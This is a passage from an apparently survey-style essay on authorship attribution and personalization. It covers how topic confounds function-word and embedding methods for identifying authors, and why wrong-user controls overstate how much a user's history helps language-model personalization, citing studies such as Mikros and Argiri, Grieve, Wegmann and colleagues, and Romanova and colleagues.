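The Federalist study could not fully separate author from topic, because Hamilton and Madison chose what to write about. Harald Baayen and colleagues (2002) separated the two more fully by having eight Dutch students each write nine texts on set topics. These included smoking, European unification, football, Little Red Riding Hood and a murder at the university (van Halteren 2004, *Linguistic Profiling for Author Recognition and Verification*). The students thought the researchers were measuring their writing skill. Because they all wrote on the same topics, an algorithm could not identify a student by topic alone.

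*Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a test of deciding which of two students had written a text. A method that counted 60 function words was right 81.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting eight punctuation marks along with 50 function words raised this to 88.1%. These are good results for texts of only 628 to 1,342 words by students with similar backgrounds, whose styles the researchers expected to be hard to tell apart.

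However, Van Halteren, who took part in the experiment, reports that principal component analysis failed completely on the 50 most frequent function words. This standard technique looks for the directions in which texts differ most, without using the authors' names. Its failure suggests that the largest differences in the students' use of function words were not between authors. Discriminant analysis, which uses the authors' names and looks for whatever separates them, reached about 60% accuracy with the 50 most frequent words, and about 80% only after an extra weighting step. Function words therefore did carry information about who wrote each text.

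### How much topic function words carry

One of those sources is topic. In *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*, Mikros and Argiri (2007) collected 200 Greek newspaper articles by two authors, 50 about culture and 50 about politics from each. They computed 68 measures that researchers had generally considered unaffected by topic, including the frequencies of function words and letters, word length, sentence length and vocabulary richness.

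A classifier using these measures identified the author of 96% of the articles. But the same kind of classifier, given the same measures and no content words, also identified the topic of 79.5% of them, where guessing would give 50%, so the measures were not independent of topic.

Mikros and Argiri then tested whether each measure differed between authors, between topics, or between authors in a way that depended on the topic. Of the ten most frequent function words, five showed no significant difference. The other five varied in frequency between authors, but four of these, the Greek words for "to", "will", "not" and "that", also varied between topics. Only *kai* ("and") varied only between authors. Mikros and Argiri suggest that function words vary with topic because they help to build phrases and link sentences, and different subjects call for different constructions.

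Topic also affected sentence length, but the effect was less obvious because the average length was about the same for both topics. One author wrote longer sentences than the other about culture but shorter ones about politics. An analyst who had learned the difference from articles on culture would have applied it backwards to articles on politics.

Mikros and Argiri next kept only the 22 measures that differed between the authors and showed no effect of topic. Accuracy at classifying topic fell to 49%, which is chance, while accuracy at classifying author fell only from 96% to 93%. This suggests that an author's habits can still be detected after the topic signal is removed.

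The 93% is probably somewhat too high, because Mikros and Argiri chose the 22 measures using the same articles they then classified. Mosteller and Wallace guarded against this problem in a simpler version of their analysis by setting aside papers for testing. The gap between Hamilton and Madison was 6.9 standard deviations in the papers used to choose the words and 4.5 in the papers set aside. The Greek study also covered only two authors and two topics, so it cannot show which words are unaffected by topic for other people and subjects. A word used at similar rates in articles on culture and politics may still vary between match reports and stories about injuries.

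### Idiolect or register

These experiments show that function words can identify authors, but not why people use them differently. One explanation is the *idiolect*, an individual's own version of a language. Dialects differ between countries, regions and cities, and on this view language also differs from person to person. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard holds that every native speaker has an idiolect. But as Wang notes, Coulthard also wrote in 2004 that nobody had begun to work out how much data would be needed to characterize an idiolect uniquely.

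Grieve argues that idiolect, a person's individual dialect, cannot explain why function-word counts succeed at identifying authors. Dialect research compares different ways to say the same thing. For example, a researcher counts how often people say "boot" out of all the times they say either "boot" or "trunk" for that part of a car. The meaning stays constant, so any difference is one of form. Function-word methods instead divide a word's count by the total number of words in the text, and "the" and "of" have no obvious alternatives to count them against. If Robin uses "of" more than Sam does, Robin may be saying different things rather than saying the same things in a different dialect.

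Grieve also does not accept two common explanations of why function words indicate authorship. The first, that they are frequent and independent of topic, only describes them and does not explain why people use them at different rates. The second, that writers use them unconsciously, is doubtful for edited texts that someone has reread many times, and unconscious habits need not be unique.

Grieve's own explanation is *register*, the way language varies with the situation and the writer's purpose. People use more pronouns in conversation than in many other situations, because they can see what the other person is referring to. They use more past tense when they tell stories. Grieve proposes that authors writing in the same situation still choose slightly different registers, and that function-word counts reflect these choices.

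To test this, Grieve took 130 columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, who both wrote about politics for the *Daily Telegraph* from a conservative standpoint. A principal component analysis of 50 function words produced a scale on which 94.6% of Hague's columns scored above zero and 91.5% of Moore's scored below it. Grieve then analysed 66 grammatical features, a method linguists use to describe registers, and obtained a second scale that separated the columnists slightly better. The columns' positions on the two scales correlated at −0.90, which is negative only because the scales run in opposite directions.

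The grammatical scale is easy to interpret. Moore tends to argue through stories, with more past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while Hague tends to argue through exposition, with more abstract nouns and predictions. The function words fit this description, as "was", "he" and "she" are more typical of Moore, and "be", "to" and "will" are more typical of Hague.

The overlap between the two sets of features makes their high correlation less striking. Both count "it", for example, and "was" is also a past-tense verb. Two columnists are also a small sample for a general theory, and Grieve calls for more research, including on how individual authors vary their register. Moore used "which" as a relative pronoun 66 times and Hague only 9 times, a difference that may be a matter of dialect after all. Grieve does not deny that idiolects exist, but argues that they are not the main reason function-word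 methods work.

If function words mainly reflect register, a writer's profile should change in a new situation, whereas an idiolect should carry over at least in part. Wang describes a 1996 pilot study in which the two largest patterns in common-word frequencies mainly reflected register, and differences between authors appeared only in the third. Crime fiction by different authors looked alike, but one author's crime fiction did not resemble the same author's literary criticism. In another study, nine authors wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Models based on function words and characters recognized them well within either form, but models trained on the classical texts performed near chance on the vernacular ones. Both results support Grieve's account, although the step from classical to vernacular Chinese is far larger than most changes of situation.

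Some evidence also favours the idiolect. Wang cites a study of six White House press secretaries who remained recognizable although they all did the same job in the same register. In another experiment, 18 people summarized the same text twice, thirty days apart, and each repeated at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared in nobody else's summaries. Personal differences therefore remained when the content and task were the same, but they may not be the differences that function-word counts measure. Grieve could also reply that press secretaries, like columnists, may choose different registers within one job. Wang does not choose between the accounts, which are compatible if people have personal habits that also shift with the situation.

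### What a match tells us about personalization

Suppose an assistant drafts a forum post for Robin, and the draft's function-word rates are closer to Robin's than to Sam's. This is evidence that the draft resembles Robin's writing style, but not that the assistant knows Robin's values. Hamilton and Madison argued for the same cause in the Federalist Papers, then against each other over American neutrality in 1793, under the names Pacificus and Helvidius. Mosteller and Wallace's main model, which used the same 30 words throughout, favored the correct author in both sets of essays. Hague and Moore had broadly similar politics, and Grieve could still tell their writing apart. A draft could therefore match Robin's use of "the" and "but" perfectly and still defend the ticket prices that Robin finds unfair.

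The link to style preferences is closer. If Grieve is right, a function-word profile partly reflects whether someone argues through stories or through exposition, and a person who writes one way may also enjoy reading it. But confirming this takes separate evidence about what the person chooses to read. Robin may use "but" often just because of arguments with other fans, and still wants formal answers from an assistant.

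Function words also only partly control for topic. In Ma and colleagues' check for stylistic shortcuts, the chosen and rejected answers covered different points, and the Greek results suggest that subject matter can affect function-word rates. Some of their function-word classifier's accuracy may therefore come from topic.

For the same reason, a match with Robin's posts is better evidence of Robin's own style if the comparison is with another fan on the same forum, because the topic and register are then roughly the same.

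## Topic leakage and failure across domains in authorship models

The data used to train authorship models rarely includes comparisons as close as the one between Robin and another fan on the same forum. These models usually learn from large collections in which each person writes about only a few subjects, so the subject of a text is a strong clue to who wrote it. Many personalization methods learn from the same kind of collection, and if authorship models rely on topic, personalization methods may too.

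### How subject comes to predict author

An author embedding is trained on pairs of texts, some by the same author and some by different authors, and it can learn any feature that distinguishes the two kinds of pair. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) studied this in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, using posts from 100 subreddits, Reddit's themed forums. Two posts by the same author came from the same subreddit about 55% of the time, compared with about 2% for randomly drawn posts by different authors.

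These figures show how well a model could do without using style. Verification studies often report the AUC, the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that guessed "same author" whenever the subreddits matched would have an AUC of about 0.77.

Wegmann and her co-authors fine-tuned RoBERTa, a general language model, on such pairs and varied only where the different author's post came from. A model trained on random pairs of authors reached an AUC of 0.79 when tested on random pairs, hardly better than the subreddit rule. Its AUC fell to 0.63 when both authors were posting in the same subreddit, and to 0.58 when they were in the same conversation. RoBERTa had scored 0.53 on those conversations before fine-tuning, so most of what the model had learned didn't help there. It would struggle to tell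 Robin from another fan in the same thread, though it might tell Robin from a gardener.

A model trained on authors from the same conversation scored between 0.69 and 0.71 on all three tests. Posts therefore carry a signal other than topic, and a model can learn it when topic doesn't help in training. But the control is imperfect. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one person in a conversation writes "my husband" and another writes "my wife", the content alone suggests that they are different people.

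### Tests labelled "cross-topic"

The obvious remedy is to test a model on topics absent from its training data, which researchers usually do by putting some topic labels in the training set and the rest in the test set. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, object that two labels can cover nearly the same topic. They examined fan fiction from PAN, a long-running series of competitions in authorship analysis, where the topic labels are fandoms, the original works that the stories build on. Random splits put "X-Men: Evolution" in the training set and "X-Men: The Movie" in the test set, and also separated "Star Wars" from "Star Wars: The Clone Wars".

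TopicFit was built to find out how much topic could contribute to performance. It masks the most frequent words, so that "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" keeps little more than "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden", and compares two texts by the words that remain. It ought to fail on new topics, but on ordinary cross-topic splits it had an AUC of 0.961, almost the same as LUAR's 0.964.

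Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects a smaller set of topics that are less alike:

1. Turn every text into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the vectors within each topic.
2. Start with the topic that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
3. Give each remaining topic a leakage score, which is its mean similarity to the topics chosen so far multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them. The highest similarity matters because a topic may have a single near-twin in the set and little in common with the rest.
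4. Add the topic with the lowest score, recompute the scores, and repeat until the set reaches a chosen size (70 topics in the main experiments).

Researchers keep only the chosen topics and divide them between training and test data. With HITS, the ranking of models varied less from one split to another.

As intended, the resampling lowered TopicFit's average over four measures from 0.874 to 0.852, while LUAR's fell only from 0.889 to 0.887. But TopicFit still had an AUC of 0.950 after the resampling. The 0.95 that Wang cites for a content-only model comes from this result, so it describes performance on the topic-controlled data.

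The figure may have stayed so high for at least two reasons. First, content words reflect personal word choice as well as topic, since one fan may write "gaffer" where another writes "manager". Second, HITS separates training topics from test topics but does not match the topics within test pairs. According to Wang, PAN's organizers found that the two texts in a same-author pair were more alike in topic than those in a different-author pair. TopicFit compares the two texts directly, so it could use that difference even on a fandom that was not in its training data.

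### What author embeddings encode

Researchers can also test the embeddings themselves with examples in which style and content conflict. Wegmann and colleagues did this in a test called STEL-or-Content. Suppose the first sentence is "cant believe we lost lol". One alternative, "gonna fix my bike l8r", has a similar style but different content. The other, "I cannot believe that we lost", has the same content in a different style. The embedding passes if it places the first sentence closer to the alternative with the similar style. Random choice would give an accuracy of 0.5.

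RoBERTa scored 0.05 before fine-tuning. The best model trained on random pairs of authors scored 0.24, and the best trained within conversations scored 0.42. All three scores are below chance, so even the best model usually placed sentences by content. That model scored 0.69 on formality but 0.04 on the use of contractions. *StyleDistance* (2024) presents an embedding trained on artificial sentences that share their content but differ in style. It reports that only models trained specifically for content independence represent style more strongly than content on this test.

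*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 models. LUAR did best at retrieval, which means finding other texts by the same author in a large pool. The retrieval score, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), is an average over all searches in which a correct text counts 1 in first place, 0.25 in fourth place, and so on. The benchmark also measures content independence, with tests like STEL-or-Content, and verification at three levels of difficulty. Topic can help at the easy and medium levels but not at the hard one. The table gives scores out of 100 for whichever of two LUAR versions was better at retrieval, for CISR (Wegmann and colleagues' conversation-trained model), and for StyleDistance.

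| Model | Retrieval | Content independence | Verification: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 77.6 | 10.6 | 86.6 | 75.9 | 61.2 |
| CISR | 45.9 | 32.3 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.2 | 75.5 | 69.2 | 62.2 |

Of these three models, LUAR ranks first when topic can help and last when it cannot. This matters for personalization because researchers also use LUAR to score how closely generated text matches a user's style.

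However, a representation can fail this test without relying on topic, so a score of 10.6 does not mean that LUAR encodes almost nothing but topic. Two sentences with the same content tend to share many function words too. STEB also reports these tests with the results averaged in a different way, and on that measure counts of function words and phrases scored only 14.5, compared with 19.8 for LUAR, although such counts leave out nearly all subject matter.

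Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about LUAR. They used a language model to paraphrase the search queries, which changed the style but kept most of the meaning. If LUAR relied mainly on topic, it should still have found the authors, but its MRR on Reddit fell from 0.263 to 0.026. SBERT, an embedding trained to represent meaning, fell from 0.043 to 0.026, so LUAR did no better than SBERT on the paraphrased queries. On fan fiction, LUAR's MRR fell less, from 0.325 to 0.139.

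Wang, Aggazzotti and their co-authors also trained LUAR with all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs masked, which removed nearly half the words. Performance on unmasked texts usually dropped, but not by much. LUAR also distinguished broad styles, such as poetry and social media posts, better than SBERT did, but news topics less well. They conclude that LUAR's embeddings are "substantially stylistic" but also carry some topic information. Wang's survey describes the same work more harshly, as showing that the embeddings capture style only loosely.

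These results are compatible with the low scores on content independence. The paraphrasing results show that LUAR depends on an author's wording to do well, while STEL-or-Content tests what happens when style and content conflict. A model may rely on style for most of its success and still place two texts on the same subject close together. The tests also use different amounts of text. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues used 16 posts or paragraphs at a time before paraphrasing, while STEL-or-Content uses single sentences, which leave little room for an author's habits to show. Paraphrasing also replaces some of an author's content words along with the grammar, so it does not test style alone.

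### What happens when the domain changes

Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, tested classifiers by swapping domains between authors. They also used fan fiction, treating each fandom as a domain. In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell two authors apart from stories in which each wrote about a different fandom. The normal test used stories in which both kept to those fandoms, while the swapped test used stories in which each wrote about the other's fandom. The classifiers used character trigrams, three-character sequences such as "ing", which many researchers had treated as a measure of style.

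In another experiment, both authors' training texts were about the same two fandoms, and their test texts were about a third fandom. The table shows accuracy in all three tests; chance accuracy is 50%.

| Classifier | Normal test | Swapped test | Two shared fandoms in training, a third in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 44.6% | 91.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.9% | 67.4% | 92.6% |
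| Support vector machine, rarer words masked | 97.2% | 90.1% | 94.8% |

Naive Bayes scored 100% in the normal test, which did not reveal how much it relied on fandom. A classifier that had learned only the fandoms would score 0% on the swapped texts, so the result of 44.6% suggests that naive Bayes had also learned something about the authors, but that the fandom outweighed it about half the time. The last column supports this reading, since naive Bayes reached 91.7% on an unfamiliar fandom with the same features once the training texts no longer tied each author to one fandom.

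A fandom combines topic with something like genre, so the swap does not show which one causes the problem. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues separated the two in an experiment that Wang describes. Twenty-one students each wrote about six topics in six genres. A classifier trained on five topics and tested on the sixth identified 94% of the authors. When it was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, it identified 82%.

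The larger loss for genre fits Grieve's argument that much of what identifies an author depends on the situation. It also suggests that a method trained on Robin's forum posts would have more trouble with a letter to the landlord than with a forum post about cycling. However, these students wrote to assigned prompts and all covered the same topics, so topic could not identify them. The 94% is therefore what a method can achieve when topic and author are not linked in the training data, which is rare in ordinary user histories.

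Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, varied the strength of that link directly. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different styles, and trained RoBERTa to recognize which translation a passage came from. They defined the overlap in content between translations as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S),

where C is the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before anything is known about the text, and I(C; S) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the passage is known. At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so a model can learn the label from content alone. At α = 1, every passage appears in all the translations, and content is no help.

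With two translations, a model trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data of the same kind, but 55.3% on data where content was no help, close to the chance level of 50%. A model trained at α = 1 scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. The α = 0 model had therefore learned much less about style, despite its higher score under its own conditions. Training with partial overlap (α = 0.4) reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. That model scored 91.5% under its own conditions and 75.5% when content was no help.

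Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could match the same passage in two translations using only the classifier's internal representation. They succeeded more than 70% of the time for models trained at α = 0 and less than 10% for models trained at α = 1. The models lost most information about content unless it helped to predict the label.

The labels in this experiment are translations, not individual authors, and the study tested only one kind of model. But the problem with the first test also applies to personalization. If a benchmark trains on some of Robin's football posts and tests on others, a method can score well by associating Robin with football, so a high score doesn't show whether it learned anything else.

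### Why masking helps some models and hurts others

If topic misleads a model, removing topic words should help. Wang describes an experiment by Zhu and Jurgens on Amazon product reviews, which suggests that a strong model can do without those words. Masking content words lowered the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, only from 0.831 to 0.786. So the remaining words and punctuation carry a good deal of information about the author. But a model that used only content words scored 0.795. Since either source alone gives nearly the full score, the small loss does not show which one the model relies on when it has both.

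In other studies, masking has produced both large gains and large losses. The table gives examples from Wang's survey, in percentages. Each row covers a different task, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Model and mask | Test condition | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, less frequent words masked | New topic | 66.2 | 75.1 |
| Classifier, less frequent words masked | New genre | 39.4 | 58.9 |
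| Classifier, less frequent words masked | Same topic | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| Character-level language model, proper nouns masked | New topic | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| Character-level language model, common nouns masked | New topic | 70.4 | 69.1 |
| Character-level language model, common nouns masked | Film reviews throughout | 64.8 | 50.5 |
| Learned author embedding, content words masked | New genre | 22.5 | 19.9 |

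Much of this pattern makes sense if masking removes both topic and personal word choice. Topic words can point to the wrong author when the topic changes between training and test, so a model may do better without them. If the topic stays the same, those words help identify the right author, and removing them lowers accuracy. Proper nouns are the safest to mask because they carry a lot of information about the subject and little about the writer's habits. Masking common nouns is riskier because some of them are words the writer chose over a synonym.

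The loss for the learned embedding is harder to explain, because the genre had changed and one might expect masking to help. In another comparison Wang reports, two fixed masks lowered an embedding's retrieval score from 22.6 to 19.1 and 10.3, while a mask learned from data raised it to 24.7. The loss might come from the type of model or from what the fixed masks remove. Wang leaves the cause open, because the studies reporting gains and those reporting losses differ in their models, masks and tasks.

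When Wang and colleagues trained LUAR, a learned embedding model, on fan fiction and masked only the proper nouns, it became better at finding authors in fan fiction, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. This counts against blaming the type of model, because learned embeddings can benefit from a fixed mask if the mask is narrow enough. But fan fiction was a favourable case, since about 35% of its nouns are proper nouns, compared with 20% to 22% in the other two collections.

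Training on texts about several topics can make an authorship classifier depend less on topic, without deleting anything from the texts. Sapkota and colleagues trained some classifiers on one topic and others on several, then tested both on a new topic. With the same number of training documents per author, the classifiers trained on several topics did significantly better in all 24 comparisons. In one, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.4%. A user history that includes Robin's posts about cooking and cycling should therefore be a better guide to Robin's style than an equally long history of football posts.

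### Three designs that control the confound

Wang recommends three kinds of test, each of which takes away a different explanation for a correct identification.

The HIATUS collections test whether a model can recognise an author across genres. They were made for a research programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and contain texts by people who each wrote board-game reviews, instructions, citizen journalism, and forum posts about literature and about science and technology. A model is given a text in one genre and must find the same author's texts in the others, so it cannot succeed by matching genre. It might still succeed by matching topic if an author returns to the same interests in every genre. For example, Robin could review a football board game and then write instructions for taking a penalty.

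The same-conversation test instead keeps the topic and situation roughly constant and changes the author, so a model must tell Robin from someone replying to Robin about the same match. The content still differs somewhat, because people in a conversation make different points and mention different facts about themselves.

Parallel texts hold content constant. Because every passage appears in every version, a model cannot use differences in subject or opinion to identify the label and has only the wording to go on. This setup is unrealistic, since people rarely write the same content as one another outside an experiment. A personalization study could approximate this setup by asking several users to express the same set of points in their own words.

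Each design leaves some explanations open, so Wang proposes testing one model with all three to see how its performance changes as genre, topic and content are controlled in turn.

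## Does the gain come from the user or from the topics in the history?

Researchers often try to answer this question with a wrong-user control, which replaces the user's history with a random person's. But this changes the topics as well as the preferences. The wrong history can also mislead the model, so the score may drop by more than the right history had raised it.

Suppose a model has to sort Robin's articles by subject. With invented figures, it might sort 77% correctly when given Robin's history, 75% with no history, and 67% with a gardener's history, which misleads it into choosing gardening. The control would then show a ten-point drop from swapping the histories, although Robin's history improved accuracy by only two points over having none.

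### Replacement histories of increasing similarity

Romanova and colleagues dealt with both problems by using replacement histories that resembled the user's own to different degrees and by training a comparison model that never received a history. Their task was an early version of LaMP-2, which LaMP's developers have since replaced with film tagging. The model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories, and always choosing the most common category gives 47.6% accuracy. The test set has 1,605 articles from 323 users, and each history consists of six of the user's earlier items.

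The language model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, and its own parameters stayed fixed. A separate encoder turned each article in the history into a vector. A small trained module then combined these vectors with the current article to produce eight new vectors, which the language model took in through added layers. Romanova and colleagues trained this system three times from different random starting points. They then changed only the history at test time, using four kinds of replacement:

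- **Random user:** the history of another user picked at random.
- **Similar user:** the history of another user with similar articles. The pairing maximized the total cosine similarity between the users' average article vectors. Mean similarity was 0.900, compared with 0.834 for random pairs.
- **Composite matched on text:** six articles by other users, chosen one at a time to bring their average vector as close as possible to that of the user's own history. Mean similarity was 0.948.
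- **Composite matched on text and category:** the same procedure, except that each replacement article also had to share the category of the article it replaced. Mean similarity was 0.941, and a typical history drew on about six different people.

The table gives average accuracy over the three training runs. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| History at test | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history, in points |
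|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.794 | – |
| Composite matched on text and category | 0.784 | 0.9 |
| Composite matched on text | 0.782 | 1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 0.771 | 2.3 |
| Similar user's | 0.758 | 3.6 |
| None, in a model trained with history | 0.745 | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 0.692 | 10.1 |

### What each difference measures

The standard wrong-user control, which swaps in a random user's history, would give the 10.1-point drop in the bottom row. But with that history, the model scores 7.9 points below the one trained without history. Most of the drop is therefore harm done by the wrong history, which makes it a poor measure of how much the right history helped.

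Hiding the history at test time gives a smaller figure, 4.8 points, but this still overestimates the benefit because the model always had a history during training and came to depend on it. A model that had learned to work without a history scored 2.6 points higher when the history was hidden.

The fairest estimate of what the history adds is therefore the 2.3-point lead over the model trained without it. The lead was between 2.1 and 2.6 points in all three runs. The estimate is still somewhat uncertain because it comes from comparing separately trained models, and retraining a simpler version of the system from the same starting point changed its accuracy by one point.

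More than half of this 2.3-point benefit did not require the user's own articles. A composite matched on text and category contains none of them, yet it scored about 1.4 points above the model trained without history. The user's own history scored another 0.9 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8. An alternative interval, based only on the variation between the three training runs, is −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

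The ranking is the same when the history is given as text instead of being compressed into vectors. Romanova and colleagues also pasted the histories into the prompt of the same language model, without any training. The model scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with no history and 58.3% with a random user's.

### Why category labels reproduce most of the drop

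In another test, the trained models received only the six category labels from a history. Accuracy was 0.767 with the user's own labels and 0.680 with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% of the 10.1-point gap with full histories.

Labels help so much because the answer is a category, and many people return to the same few categories. Six labels from Robin's history might include "sports" four times, which makes "sports" a good guess for the next article. The gardener's labels would lead to a different guess.

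The results for different groups of articles fit this explanation. Compared with hiding the history, showing the user's own history raised accuracy by 9.7 points on the 850 articles whose correct category appeared in it, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the other 755. Compared with a similar user's history, the user's own gave 9.6 points higher accuracy when only it contained the correct category, and 4.6 points lower accuracy when only the similar user's did.

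It also took a large change to the history to lower the score much. Replacing one or two of the six articles lowered it by at most about half a point, perhaps because the remaining articles still showed the person's main categories.

However, the 86% is a share of the drop caused by a wrong history, not of the benefit of the right one. With the user's own labels alone, the models did slightly worse than the model trained without history (0.767 against 0.771). They were not trained on histories made only of labels, so this result may understate what labels can contribute. The models were also doing more than choosing the most frequent of the six labels, which is right only 43.6% of the time.

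### Users the model has not seen before

All 323 test users also appear in the training data, so a model could do well by memorizing them. Kumar and colleagues anticipated this problem in LongLaMP, which has one version for known users and another for new ones. Romanova and colleagues split their users in half, trained models on each half, and tested every model on both halves. The table shows how far the user's own history leads, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

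| Compared with | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| History hidden at test | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite matched on text | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Composite matched on text and category | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

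The standard control still shows a drop of almost eight points for new users. But their own histories were only 0.8 points better than no history, and the interval includes zero. The true gain may be even smaller, because hiding the history at test time overstated the benefit in the main experiment. A researcher who ran only the standard control could report strong personalization for users who gained little or nothing from it.

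The lead may be larger among known users because the model recognizes them. Romanova and colleagues also trained models with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, always the same one. These models reached an accuracy of 0.789 with the borrowed histories, close to the 0.794 of models trained with users' own histories. When they were given the users' own histories at test time, their accuracy fell to 0.761. The models may have used the borrowed history to identify the user and recall the categories of that user's past articles. They could also have learned something from the content of the borrowed histories, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

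New users' histories may still be useful despite these results. The models had only half of the users to learn from, and the intervals include a benefit of about two points.

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) looked for one instruction that would help a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, summarize any user's history. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote a handwritten instruction and kept the version that gave the best predictions for 30 validation users. On 200 new users, that version did no better than the original.

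Byrne and colleagues then repeated the procedure with histories assigned to the wrong users. The score that guided the search hardly changed. On a categorization task, it was 3.3 points higher with the right histories (95% interval −5.0 to 11.7), so it did little to favor instructions that drew out personal information. But the interval is wide, and the true difference could be large. On a rating task, pasting in a user's relevant past reviews gave much better predictions than any summary, which suggests that summaries lose useful detail. Both methods used the same person's history, so the comparison doesn't show whether another person's reviews would have worked as well.

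### Other tasks and individual users

Romanova and colleagues found no clear difference between the user's own history and a random user's on four other LaMP tasks:

| Task | Measure | Own history | Random user's history | History hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.670 | 0.676 |
| Predicting a product rating | Mean error in stars (lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.447 |
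| Writing a news headline | ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Writing a scholarly title | ROUGE-1 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.497 |

The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Hiding the history also made little difference, so there was no gain to attribute to either the user or the topics. The tasks may still contain personal information that this system failed to use.

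A small trial on the current film-tagging version of LaMP-2 gave a different result. For new users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. All three kinds of history helped about equally, perhaps because they showed the model what kind of answer to give. But the trial was a single training run and didn't include a model trained without history for comparison.

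A few users could also benefit greatly even if the average effect is near zero. In the main experiment, the 10% of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total difference between using a user's own history and using a random user's. This may not mean that personalization works for a minority, because each user had only about five test articles, so a single changed prediction moves a user's accuracy by about 20 points.

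Romanova and colleagues redistributed the test results among users at random to see how much unevenness chance would produce. This preserved the average effect but removed any real differences between users. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all users have equal effects and close to 1 when a few users account for nearly all of the effect. It was 0.761 in the real data and averaged 0.758 after redistribution, so chance can explain why the effect seemed concentrated in a minority of users. The effects varied slightly more between users than chance predicted, but five articles per user are too few to identify who benefits.

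### Evidence that the user's own records matter

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*. They fine-tuned a model with 250 million parameters on six LaMP tasks, adding one past item to each request and varying whether it came from the same user and whether it was relevant to the request. Relevant items from the user's own history worked best on almost all tasks. Relevant items from other people helped on film tagging and scholarly titles but hurt on the other four tasks.

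The comparison may favour the user's own items because it did not control for relevance. Wu and colleagues drew other people's items from a random pool the size of an average user's history. If Robin wants help with a post about penalties, Robin's history may contain dozens of posts about them, while a random pool of the same size may contain none. Romanova and colleagues could find closer matches for their composites because they searched the items of all other users.

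Wu and colleagues also tested which part of a history helps: the inputs, such as film descriptions, or the responses that the user wrote or approved, such as tags. They combined inputs from one source with responses from another and found that the responses mattered more. Matching each response to its correct input usually made little difference. The exception was product ratings, since a "4" means little without the review it belongs to. Leaving out the inputs also made room for more responses in the prompt, which raised the F1 score for film tagging from 0.571 to 0.626.

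This finding fits the preference view, because users express their tastes in their responses. But it also fits the results with category labels, since past tags show which tags a person tends to use. Similarly, paper titles show a researcher's topics as well as their wording. The useful information in the responses could therefore concern taste, habit or subject matter.

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues controlled relevance more closely by comparing a user's record with three matched records by other people. They measured how much the user's record raised the log-probability of the user's actual output, averaged over its tokens, and subtracted the average increase from the three matched records, counting harmful effects as zero. They then trained a selector to favour records with a large difference, provided that the full selection was better than no history.

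Next they replaced the selected records and measured the gain again, with a nine-billion-parameter model on six LaMP tasks:

| Records in the prompt | Gain over no history, in log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| User's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| User's own, with inputs and responses mismatched | 0.018 |
| Records from random other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole selection | 0.005 |

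Matched records from other people kept 59% of the gain, while the other 41% required the user's own records. This is stronger evidence for an individual contribution than the news task provides. It may overstate the contribution in ordinary systems, though, because the selector was designed to choose records that other people's could not easily replace. Suitable matches also existed for only 87.5% of the records. Final outputs were only slightly worse with matched records, scoring 99.1 on a scale where the user's own records score 100.

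Correct pairing mattered more here than in the study by Wu and colleagues. The user's own records with mismatched responses helped less than intact records from other people. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that a record can help simply by being a good example of the task.

The part of the gain that did depend on the user may not reflect a preference. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as the effect of replacing a record, not as the causal effect of a user's preferences. They also had three annotators compare headlines and tweets from their method with those from another method for selecting records. The annotators favored Liu and colleagues' method in about 61% of the comparisons on consistency with the user's style, but in only 54% to 56% on faithfulness to the task. Writing style may therefore account for some of what the user's own records added.

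### When similar users have different preferences

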